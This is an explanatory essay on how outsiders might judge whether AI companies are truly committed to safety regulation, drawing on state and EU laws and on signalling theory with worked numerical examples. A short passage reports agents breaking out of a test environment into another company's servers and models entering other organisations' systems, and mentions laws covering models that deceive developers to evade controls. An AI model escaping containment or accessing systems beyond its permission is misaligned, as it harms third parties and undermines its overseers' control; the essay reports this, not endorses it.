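# Costly signals of commitment to safety regulation by AI companies, and why they are hard to identify

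## What does it mean for an AI company to commit to safety regulation?

A costly signal of commitment to safety regulation is an act that shows an AI company would accept binding safety rules even where they hurt its business, because a company unwilling to accept them would lose too much by doing the same. The concept comes from economics and international relations. It matters for AI because several developers of the most capable general models say they want governments to regulate them. Outsiders have no direct way to find out whether these companies would still want regulation if a rule made them give up a product launch or a lead over a rival.

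The relevant AI companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; xAI; and a few others. American state laws identify them by size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares three state laws, the most extensive duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed that computing threshold so far, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

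### What safety regulation requires

Safety regulation in this sense concerns large-scale harm. California, New York and Illinois all define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. Copyright, privacy and chatbots for children are separate fields of law, and a company can welcome rules in one field while fighting them in another.

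The least demanding duty is to publish a safety plan. All three states require large developers to write a "frontier AI framework", which explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must follow its plan, but the law lets it decide most of the content, including the danger thresholds.

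Incident reporting rules leave the company less discretion. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. But the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the act separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

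Outside audits go further, because someone other than the company judges whether it kept to its plan. Illinois is the first American state to require them. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and may not make the fee depend on the findings. It must also show the auditor unredacted documents, though it may forbid the auditor from copying or removing them.

A licence would require a company to get official approval before it trains or releases a model. None of the three state laws requires one. The Illinois law comes closest in form. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement gives names, addresses and owners, and no official has to find the model safe. Direct limits on training or release appear mostly in bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And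 Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two: the FRONTIER Act, which would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

Some of these duties burden a company far more than others. A safety plan takes staff time, while a suspension order could make a company lose its main product. A listener therefore learns very little from a company's statement that it "supports regulation" until the company names the rule.

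As of December 2026, safety rules bind AI companies in the European Union and California. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million and restrict their access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's rules on frameworks and audits start a year later. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute, and the FRONTIER Act is still being revised in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

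### Four meanings of "commit"

People describe four different things as an AI company's commitment to safety regulation, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. In the case of outside audits, a company can say that audits are a good idea. It can support a bill that would require them. It can hire an auditor before the law requires it to, and promise to keep doing so. Or it can sign a contract that lets the auditor publish whatever it finds and makes the company forfeit a large sum if it ends the arrangement early.

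A company can say it supports regulation and still oppose every proposed rule, because general support doesn't specify which rule, who enforces it or when it starts. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel in December 2026 at which a Utah legislator, the head of a technology trade group and a privacy advocate all agreed that AI needs more oversight, but disagreed about whether a national law should override the state laws that already provide some.

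Supporting a particular bill is more definite, since anyone can read the text and work out what compliance would cost. OpenAI, for example, endorsed SB 315 in Illinois. But an endorsement is at most evidence of what a company wants, because it creates no obligation. If the bill fails, the company doesn't have to do anything, and if it passes, it binds the companies that opposed it equally.

When a company acts as if a rule were already in force, outsiders can immediately compare its conduct with its promise. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework that follows the requirements of the three state laws. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. That commitment is only partly voluntary, because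 signatories largely undertake to meet duties that the AI Act imposes anyway. However, a company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise.

Making a breach costly or impossible removes some of that freedom. A company can do this by contract or through its own constitution, and sometimes the state does it. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's Attorney General will be able to seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so what began as a voluntary promise acquires legal force. That force is modest, because a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and the highest penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million, or 0.6% of the minimum revenue at which these duties apply.

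The four do not form a scale of sincerity. A company might bind itself to strict audits and still oppose an audit bill that it thinks is badly drafted. Another might sincerely want a law but decline to act before it passes, because being the only company audited is a disadvantage, whereas a law spreads the burden. Miles Brundage argues similarly in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that a legal requirement to share information spares companies the commercial risk of sharing it alone. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI, and the argument suits companies, but it is sound, with the drawback that a company that never intends to accept audits can make it too.

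### What outsiders cannot see

An AI company knows its own test results, its plans for the next model and roughly what its directors would do if a safety rule threatened a year's lead over competitors. Outsiders have to guess, which economists call an information asymmetry. Brundage's example is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. This happened even though cars are far simpler than general AI models and regulators had been measuring exhaust for decades.

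Events in 2026 showed that regulators can lack information about safety incidents even where the law requires disclosure. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The AI Act requires companies to report such incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, confirmed in November that reports had arrived. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported from a meeting with her in Lisbon that she still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Her officials were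 asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. This limits signalling, since a company cannot reveal what it does not know. An inspector can count incidents but cannot check a company's intentions in the same way, because no record shows how its board will act in a situation that has not yet arisen. The directors may not know either.

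Legislators have the most obvious use for knowing whether a company is committed to safety regulation. If they knew that it would stand by strict rules even when the rules began to hurt it, they could trust its advice on drafting and send their inspectors elsewhere. They would discount its testimony, and write audits and heavier fines into the law, if they knew that it would withdraw its support when a serious bill came to a vote.

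Employees see more than legislators do, but usually only their own part of the company. An employee who joined because of the company's stated concern for safety might leave, or report a problem to the authorities, if they learned that the directors did not share that concern. The Illinois law protects employees who make such reports only if their job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

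Investors and legislators may want to hear opposite things. A company that would accept a year's delay for safety would earn its money later, so an investor who knew this might pay less for its shares. An investor who feared lawsuits and bans might instead pay more, because the company's caution could make them less likely. A company that needs both money and political goodwill therefore has a reason to keep its statements vague enough to please both groups.

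Rivals need to know whether they can be careful without falling behind. Brundage argues that developers find it easier to take precautions when they know their competitors are doing the same, and that they cut more corners when they cannot tell. If he is right, a believable signal from one company could change how another behaves without any new law.

The public decides how to vote and which products to use. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Most of those voters will never read a safety framework, so they depend on journalists, experts and officials to tell them which companies are sincere.

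Disclosing internal information would help all of these people, but only up to a point, because Brundage observes that the information needed to show that a developer is harmless may itself compromise security, privacy or trade secrets. Besides an accurate account of what a company is doing now, he wants outsiders to be able to count on visible warning if its plans change, early enough for them to respond. Brundage is concerned with whether a developer endangers others. That is a separate question from whether it would accept regulation, since a careful company might resist every law and a reckless one might welcome a weak law.

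### Cheap talk, costly signals and credible commitments

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without sacrifice or penalty, whether or not it is true. For example, a man who wants to rent a flat tells the landlord that he is quiet. He may well be, but a noisy applicant would say the same, so the landlord learns almost nothing. Cheap talk works well enough between people who want the same thing, such as two friends arranging where to meet. It fails when the speaker gains from being believed regardless of the facts, as an AI company hoping for lenient treatment often does.

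A costly signal is an act whose cost makes it less attractive to a sender who lacks the quality it is meant to show. For example, a used-car seller's offer to pay for all repairs in the first year costs the seller little if the car is sound and a lot if it is not. Buyers can treat the offer as evidence that the car is sound, because the owner of a bad car would rather not make it.

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect will be kept. For example, a house buyer pays a deposit, which he loses if he withdraws. This gives him a strong reason to complete the purchase even if he no longer wants the house, so the owner can turn others away without knowing anything about the buyer's character.

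The car seller's offer reveals something about the seller, whereas the deposit changes what the buyer will want to do later. One act can do both, but the difference matters for AI companies because their leaders and circumstances change. Evidence that the current directors care about safety loses value when new directors arrive, while a penalty for breaking a promise applies to whoever is in charge. Such a penalty also takes away flexibility, and Brundage concedes that some parties may find that unacceptable.

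Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought these ideas into AI policy in 2023 with *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report defines costly signals as statements or actions whose sender would suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. It distinguishes four kinds of cost and applies the scheme to military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI" and companies' releases of large language models.

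## When does paying a cost make a promise believable?

A legislator listening to an AI company faces the same information asymmetry as an employer interviewing a stranger. Every applicant has a reason to claim to be a good worker. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how education could solve the employer's problem even if students learned nothing useful, but only if education is harder for some people than for others.

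### Spence's model

Spence imagined two groups of workers, one producing 1 unit for the employer and the other producing 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2, counting both money and effort. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and sets wages to match. Workers therefore get either no education or exactly y*, because any extra education would bring no extra pay.

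A less productive worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so he goes without if y* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − y*/2 with education, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. If the employer's requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer's later experience confirms the original belief.

The same arithmetic applies to two types of AI company. A committed company would accept binding safety rules at real cost to itself, while an opportunist would accept them only if they were profitable. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders' trust is worth 10 to either company, because officials inspect a trusted company less and safety-minded engineers are more willing to work there. Each company can try to win that trust by letting outside inspectors test its models for a year. The inspections would cost the committed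 company 6, mostly in staff time, and the opportunist 14, because it would also have to repair the faults the inspectors found and might miss a product launch. The committed company would gain 4 by inviting the inspectors and the opportunist would lose 4, so only the committed company invites them.

Now suppose that Congress is about to decide whether to require licences, and trust becomes worth 20. The committed company gains 14 from the inspections and the opportunist gains 6. Both invite the inspectors, and outsiders can no longer tell them apart, although the costs are the same as before. If trust were worth only 5, neither company would send an invitation, and outsiders would again learn nothing. Economists call the first outcome separating and the other two pooling. The companies separate when:

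cost to the committed company < value of trust < cost to the opportunist

Inviting inspectors makes a promise believable because it costs the opportunist more than the committed company, not because the cost is large. If inspections cost both companies 9, both would invite inspectors when trust was worth 10, and if inspections cost both 11, neither would. No value of trust separates two companies that face the same cost. But an act that cost the committed company nothing and the opportunist 11 would separate them perfectly. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) accordingly requires a credible signal to be costly for a dishonest sender, but not necessarily for an honest one. When a company announces that it has spent a billion dollars on safety, a sceptic should therefore ask how much more the same act would have cost a company that did not mean it.

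The two types may also value trust differently. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state would gain more from its rivals' trust than a peaceful one, since it could dominate them later if they did not attack first. An opportunistic AI company could be in a similar position if it planned to use lighter supervision to cut corners. If trust were worth 16 to the opportunist in the example, it would pay 14 for the inspections and still gain 2. The inspections must therefore cost the opportunist more than trust is worth to it, not just more than they cost the other type.

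In practice, costs also vary for reasons unrelated to sincerity, such as the age of a company's software, so a signal is usually evidence of commitment but not proof. Suppose there are 100 committed companies and 100 opportunists, and 90 of the committed companies and 30 of the opportunists invite inspectors. A company that invites them then has a 75% chance of being committed (90 out of 120), and one that doesn't has a 12.5% chance (10 out of 80). If 90 of each type had invited inspectors, the chance would have stayed at 50%.

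Spence also showed that raising the education requirement can be pure waste. A level of 1.9 sorts workers no better than a level of 1.1, but productive workers need more education to reach it. With two equally large groups, even the productive workers would be better off if nobody used education as a signal and everyone earned the average wage of 1.5. Likewise, an AI company's extravagant gesture may reveal no more than a smaller one that opportunists would already avoid.

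In some cases no suitable signal exists. If workers could buy education only in amounts of 1 or 3, Spence's productive workers could not distinguish themselves, because 1 is too easy to imitate and 3 costs more than they would gain from the higher wage. An AI company might have the same problem if it could only publish a policy document or stop training models. A committed company would then look like the others, and the lack of a signal would be weak evidence that it wasn't committed.

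Employers in the model hire repeatedly, see how each worker performs, and correct their beliefs. Legislators, by contrast, deal with a handful of AI companies and find out which type a company is only when a safety rule seriously hurts it. They could therefore be wrong for years about what it means when a company invites inspectors in.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Spence left reputation out of his model because most job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one. AI companies deal with the same officials, customers and journalists year after year, so they can lose something later by breaking their word. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares this kind of loss in international politics with costs that leaders pay at once.

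A leader who wants to make a threat believable can sink costs, for example by spending money to mobilise troops. The money is gone whether or not he goes to war. Or he can tie his hands by making the threat in public, so that voters will punish him if he backs down. Fearon called this punishment an audience cost, and the leader avoids it if he carries out the threat.

When a leader sinks a cost, observers infer that he cares about the dispute, since someone who cared less would have kept the money. But the expense gives him no new reason to fight. Tying his hands does, because it makes backing down worse for him than before. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between signalling and commitment, which earlier work on international relations had often muddled.

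Leaders in Fearon's models never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found the absence of bluffing puzzling, because the reasoning that rules it out in the model does not seem to hold in every real case. A possible explanation is that real acts combine both methods. Mobilising troops costs money, but it also improves the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) includes both effects in one model and finds that bluffing becomes possible.

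An AI company's acts also usually combine the two kinds of signal. If it announces a year of outside inspections, the staff time it has already spent is a sunk cost, and the embarrassment it would suffer by ending them early ties its hands. An outsider who wants to know how long the inspections will last should look mainly at that potential embarrassment.

### When a company would keep its promise

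A company that cares only about its own advantage keeps a promise if:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose a company promises not to release a model until outside auditors approve it. If it releases the model early, it has a 50% chance of being caught and the penalty is 12, so the expected penalty is 6. The company waits if an early release would bring in 5, but breaks its promise if the release would bring in 50. Better detection alone would not prevent this, since even certain detection would raise the expected penalty only to 12. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 100 to make the company wait.

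Sunk costs do not appear in this condition. If the company spent 14 on audits last year, it is 14 poorer whether it waits or not, so the expense cancels out. Outsiders can still learn from past spending how much the company cares about safety, which does affect the decision. Suppose a committed company would count an unsafe release as a loss of 8 even if nobody ever found out. Adding the expected penalty of 6 brings its expected loss to 14, so it would turn down a gain of 12 that an opportunist would take, but not a gain of 50. Commitment in this sense is a matter of degree, and evidence that a company resisted a small temptation doesn't show that it would resist a large one.

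The fines in current laws show how much the size of the penalty matters. If officials had an even chance of catching a breach, the expected fine under New York's $3 million maximum would be at most $1.5 million, which by itself would not deter a breach that earned the company more. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's 3% maximum would be €600 million, and the expected fine at the same odds would be at most €300 million. Losing customers and employees could add to the expected loss in either case, but only if they learned of the breach and cared about it.

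A penalty also affects whether an opportunist makes the promise at all. Assume again that outsiders' trust is worth 10 to the company, that the company receives this benefit before anyone catches it, and that the chance of being caught is 0.5. The table gives the opportunist's total payoff in three invented cases.

| What the opportunist does | Gain 5, penalty 12 | Gain 50, penalty 12 | Gain 50, penalty 24 |
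|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise and releases early | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Makes the promise and waits | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Makes the promise and releases early | 9 | 54 | 48 |

When the gain is 5, the opportunist makes the promise and keeps it. When the gain is 50 and the penalty is 12, it makes the promise, benefits from being trusted and releases the model anyway. Doubling the penalty to 24 raises the expected penalty to 12, which is more than trust is worth, so the opportunist prefers not to promise. A committed company that intends to wait can still make the promise, because it doesn't expect to pay the penalty. A penalty can therefore deter opportunists from making a promise even when it is far too small to make them keep one.

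This works only if the opportunist can foresee how much it would gain by breaking the promise. A company that expects a gain of 5 will promise sincerely under either penalty, then break the promise if the gain turns out to be 50. Patell and Guest call the underlying difficulty the power shift problem. They think it is especially serious for AI because the technology could make the sender much richer or stronger than it was when it made the promise.

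They also doubt that audiences would always impose the penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, particularly if the United States benefited. An AI company's shareholders might be just as forgiving if breaking a safety promise increased profits. Before relying on a public promise, outsiders need to know who would be harmed if the company broke it and whether those people have any power over the company.

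### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost is conditional. The sender incurs a sunk cost now, whatever happens later, while a sender with tied hands incurs a cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Because timing and conditionality can vary separately, there are two more combinations, which Quek called instalment costs and reducible costs. The table shows all four, with a possible act by an AI company in each cell.

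| | The company bears the cost whatever it does later | The cost depends on whether the company keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays now | Sunk cost: it gives a public testing institute a grant that it cannot get back | Reducible cost: it pays a deposit and gets it back if it admits auditors as promised |
| The company pays later | Instalment cost: it signs a ten-year contract, which it cannot cancel, to fund outside inspectors | Tied hands: it signs a contract under which it forfeits a large sum if it shuts the auditors out |

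Quek illustrates instalment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and maintaining it is an instalment cost that continues for years. Sometimes the sender cannot stop paying, for example because dismantling the base would cost more than keeping it. In other cases it can stop, and its future payments are believable only if its hands are tied in some way. A company's pledge to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research every year is of this weaker kind unless a contract or a law stops the company from cutting the budget.

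Reducible costs make a promise or threat more believable by reducing what the sender would lose by carrying it out. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation caused immediate trouble and expense, but it would have reduced the losses in a war, which made the threat of war more believable.

Quek describes three ways to do this, and each has a counterpart for AI companies. The sender can prepay part of the later cost, as a company would by paying its auditors three years ahead. It can prepare in ways that lower the later cost, for example by redesigning its computer systems so that inspectors can work without interrupting anyone. Or it can accept a political loss that it will recover if events prove it right. For example, a government that raises taxes for defence is unpopular until a war comes.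 Similarly, a company that prepares for a strict law annoys its investors but looks sensible to them once the law passes.

The right-hand column of the table matters most for whether a company will keep its promise. A grant or a ten-year contract doesn't affect that later decision, because the company pays whether or not it keeps the promise. A deposit of 12 and a forfeit of 12 make breaking the promise equally expensive on paper, but someone else already holds the deposit, so nobody has to collect from a company that has become very powerful or gone bankrupt. For this reason, Patell and Guest regard reducible costs as among the more promising signals, and they suggest putting assets in escrow with a third party. They concede that the sums might still be too small.

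CSET's *Decoding Intentions* uses Quek's four categories but defines a costly signal more narrowly, as one whose sender suffers a loss if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender incurs whether or not it backs down.

Several of the report's examples could fit more than one category. It lists licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms under sunk costs, and the money a company spends preparing its first application is one. But the company also pays every year to stay compliant, which is an instalment cost, and may lose its licence if it breaks the conditions, which ties its hands. When a government makes licences compulsory, the requirement may show that the government is serious, but a company that applies for one shows only that it wants to stay in business.

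CSET also lists testing facilities, which are expensive to build and run, as an example of sunk costs. If a company builds one to meet a future testing law more cheaply, part of the expense is reducible. CSET lists continuing verification of AI systems as an instalment cost, but strictly speaking it is one only if the company cannot stop the verification.

The examples of reducible costs, which include investments in more interpretable models (ones whose inner workings people can understand), raise a different difficulty. CSET describes reducible costs as ones that the sender's later actions can offset, whereas Quek requires the sender to offset them by carrying out the threat or promise. A company might recover its spending on interpretability by selling a better product, even if it opposed every safety law. In that case, the investment gives it no extra reason to keep a promise about regulation.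 Similarly, a public commitment to test models is cheap talk rather than tied hands unless someone would punish the company for skipping the tests.

### Quek's experiments

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website in December 2017. Everyone read about two unnamed countries with a territorial dispute. Country X threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each person to one kind of cost and to one of three amounts (0, 2 or 10) on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the reducible-cost version, for example, X had paid 10 and would get back a value of 10 if it carried out its threat. The respondents then judged how likely X was to do so, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Their average answers were:

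| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost and a high reducible cost each made the threat clearly more believable than no cost did. The evidence for tied hands is weaker. If the cost had no effect, a difference as large as the one between 4.45 and 4.91 would still appear in about one in 29 experiments, and Quek made a dozen such comparisons. The difference between no cost and a high instalment cost could easily be noise, since one that large would appear by chance in about one in seven experiments. Quek suggests that people discount future costs.

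The most surprising result was that a cost of 2 was no more convincing than a cost of 0 for sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs. The averages were slightly lower for a cost of 2, but not by enough to rule out chance. One explanation, which Quek traces to Fearon, is that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. Respondents knew that the scale went up to 10, so a country that paid 2 appeared to have chosen not to pay more. In Spence's model, a small cost is also unconvincing, because both types will pay a cost that is small compared with the value of trust. An AI company that funds a very small audit programme might therefore gain no more credibility than one that only talks about audits, especially if everyone knows it could afford more.

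Reducible costs were the exception, since even the small one raised the average by 0.93. Quek tentatively suggests that people expect a sender to want its money back. Psychologists have found that people often take greater risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain. This would help explain why respondents reacted so differently to reducible costs and tied hands, which give X nearly the same incentive. X is better off by 2 if it carries out the threat, whether it has a reducible cost of 2 or its hands are tied by a penalty of 2.

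But the wording may also have affected the results. At a cost of 0, all four versions describe the same costless threat, yet their averages ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than the 0.85 points that a high sunk cost added. It is therefore safer to compare numbers within a row than between rows. The reducible-cost version had more room to rise because it started from the lowest average.

The experiments measured what people believed, which can be wrong. In a 2016 study, Quek had participants play games for money in which some of them could pay to back up a threat. Players whom he had randomly given a strong reason to fight were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. But their opponents did not use this information, and were just as likely to give in whether or not a player had paid. Similarly, an AI company could send an informative signal that legislators ignored, or win their trust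 with one that any opportunist could have sent.

### From threats to promises, and from countries to companies

A company that promises to accept safety rules is reassuring its audience, whereas Country X was threatening its neighbour. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder. A country that really is tough can often show it with a signal that does it little harm, but one that wants to appear peaceful may have to lower its defences, which is dangerous even if its intentions are good. An AI company that opens its systems to inspectors takes a comparable risk, because it might expose trade secrets while its rivals expose nothing. Some committed companies will refuse, which makes it easier for opportunists to refuse without standing out.

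Yoder adds that the receiver of a reassuring signal often can't tell which issue it concerns. A company might welcome strict rules on biological weapons, which hardly affect its business, and encourage legislators to see this as support for safety regulation in general. If it actually opposes any rule that could delay a release, legislators can learn little from its conduct on biological weapons about how it will respond to such a rule.

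Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment from which Takei (2025) concluded that audience costs can make reassurances credible. This reduces the doubt about whether results on threats apply to promises, but the experiment too concerned relations between countries.

Testing these ideas on companies would require looking at both what they do and what observers believe. Voluntary environmental programmes are a useful comparison because companies choose whether to join and researchers can measure pollution. If membership works as a signal, the companies that join should already pollute less than similar companies that stay out. If it works by changing incentives, members should reduce their pollution more than non-members after they join. A programme could show either effect without the other. If joining requires little money or effort, nobody checks on members, and the reputation is valuable,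 Spence's model predicts that heavy polluters will join too.

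## Why is it hard to tell a costly signal from self-interest?

When an AI company endorses a safety bill, outsiders can read the endorsement and the bill, but they cannot see the net cost, which is the cost of endorsing minus whatever the company gains from it. They also don't know what the company expected to happen if it stayed quiet. They therefore have to judge the company's commitment from an act that an opportunist might also have found worthwhile.

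### How much an endorsement should change an outsider's mind

In a hypothetical industry of 1,000 AI companies, 300 are committed to safety regulation and 700 are opportunists. Before a company acts, an outsider should put the chance that it is committed at 30%. A mild bill requires little more than a published safety plan, and 90% of the committed companies and 60% of the opportunists endorse it. A strict bill forbids some profitable releases, and 50% of the committed companies and 5% of the opportunists endorse it.

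| What the company does | Committed companies | Opportunists | Chance that such a company is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the mild bill | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| Does not endorse the mild bill | 30 | 280 | 10% |
| Endorses the strict bill | 150 | 35 | 81% |
| Does not endorse the strict bill | 150 | 665 | 18% |

Endorsing the mild bill raises the chance that a company is committed only from 30% to 39%, because most opportunists endorse it too. Endorsing the strict bill raises it to 81%, because a committed company is 10 times as likely as an opportunist to endorse that bill, compared with 1.5 times as likely for the mild one.

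If a company doesn't endorse the strict bill, the chance that it is committed falls only to 18%, because half of the committed companies don't endorse it either. Failing to endorse the mild bill lowers the chance further, because nearly every committed company would endorse it. A strict bill is therefore better for identifying committed companies, and a mild one is better for exposing opportunists.

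People who start with different opinions can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Someone who initially gave the company a 10% chance of being committed should move to 53% when it endorses the strict bill, while someone who started at 60% should move to 94%.

Repeated endorsements add less evidence of commitment than they appear to, because an opportunist that has a reason to endorse one mild bill probably has the same reason to endorse others. If a company endorsed ten mild bills and each endorsement were independent evidence, the chance that it was committed would be 96%. If an opportunist would have endorsed all ten for the same reason, the chance stays close to 39%, the figure after one endorsement.

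The 81% depends heavily on the assumption that only 5% of opportunists would endorse the strict bill. If 40% of them had a hidden reason to endorse it, the chance would be 35%, barely above the starting point. Nobody can look up the share of opportunists who would endorse the bill, so outsiders have to estimate it by working out what an opportunist might gain.

### Why an opportunist might support a safety law

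A rule can hurt a company's rivals more than it hurts the company. Suppose compliance costs a company 5, but the rule weakens its rivals and brings the company 8 in new business. The company gains 3 overall, and it can still truthfully tell legislators that the rule is expensive. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* uses a similar mechanism to explain why some firms lobby for climate rules that increase their own production costs. They do so because they expect to adapt cheaply, and the rules shift market share towards such firms. An AI company with a large testing team could hope to benefit in the same way from a law that required every AI company to test.

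Critics often suspect AI companies of supporting regulation out of self-interest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that big technology companies that call for regulation often help to shape it, and have strong incentives to favour rules they are best placed to satisfy. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers. Both groups want to ban Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the ban brings them customers. If the comparison is right, legislators cannot infer anything about the companies on the same side from the advocates' sincerity.

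Companies can profit from regulation without asking for more of it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because industry might capture it, observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers. The suspicion that companies support regulation to hurt rivals also does not fully fit the American state laws. The most extensive duties in those laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the rivals hurt by them would have to be other large companies, not start-ups.

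Legislators can test for this motive by changing who pays for testing. Suppose an amendment funded the rivals' testing, so that the company gained only 1 from their difficulties instead of 8. The rule would then have a net cost of 4 for the company, and only a committed company would still support it.

A company may also support a mild law to avoid a strict one. Suppose a strict law would cost it 20 and has a 50% chance of passing, for an expected cost of 10. A mild law would cost 4 but reduce the strict law's chance of passing to 10%, bringing the total expected cost to 6. Supporting the mild law therefore saves the company 4 in expectation, but outsiders who don't know how worried it was about the strict law will think it sacrificed 4.

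The 2009 US tobacco law shows how a law can obstruct stricter rules. According to *Compromise or Capitulation?*, the law stopped state and local governments from setting their own product standards, except on fire safety. States had earlier been able to develop fire safety standards for cigarettes while the industry blocked federal action. The law also told federal officials to consider whether a new rule was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband, which gave companies grounds for years of lawsuits.

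If an AI company supports a mild law to avoid a stricter one, its support should weaken once the strict proposal is dead, or once legislators remove a clause that overrides state laws. Losing support after the clause is removed is weaker evidence of self-interest, because a committed company might also prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. A better test is whether the company would accept the strict proposal as a national law.

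Specialists seem to worry more about weak rules than about rules that drive out competitors. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. These are opinions, not a count of cases, but they suggest that support for a mild law deserves at least as much scrutiny as support for a burdensome one.

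Supporting regulation can also help a company recruit engineers and reassure customers. These benefits add to the value of being trusted, which may then exceed what an opportunist loses by sending the signal. Committed companies benefit too, so benefiting does not count against a company. Outsiders can look at what the company does where recruits and customers are unlikely to notice, such as in technical comments to a government agency, and at whether it keeps its position after that position becomes unpopular with the people it wants to hire.

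An act that seems to hurt a company's own sales can still be self-interested. Philip Morris, the cigarette maker, funded programmes to help people stop smoking. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, studied the company's internal documents from 1998 to 2005 and traced its early funding of programmes for young people to concerns about regulation.

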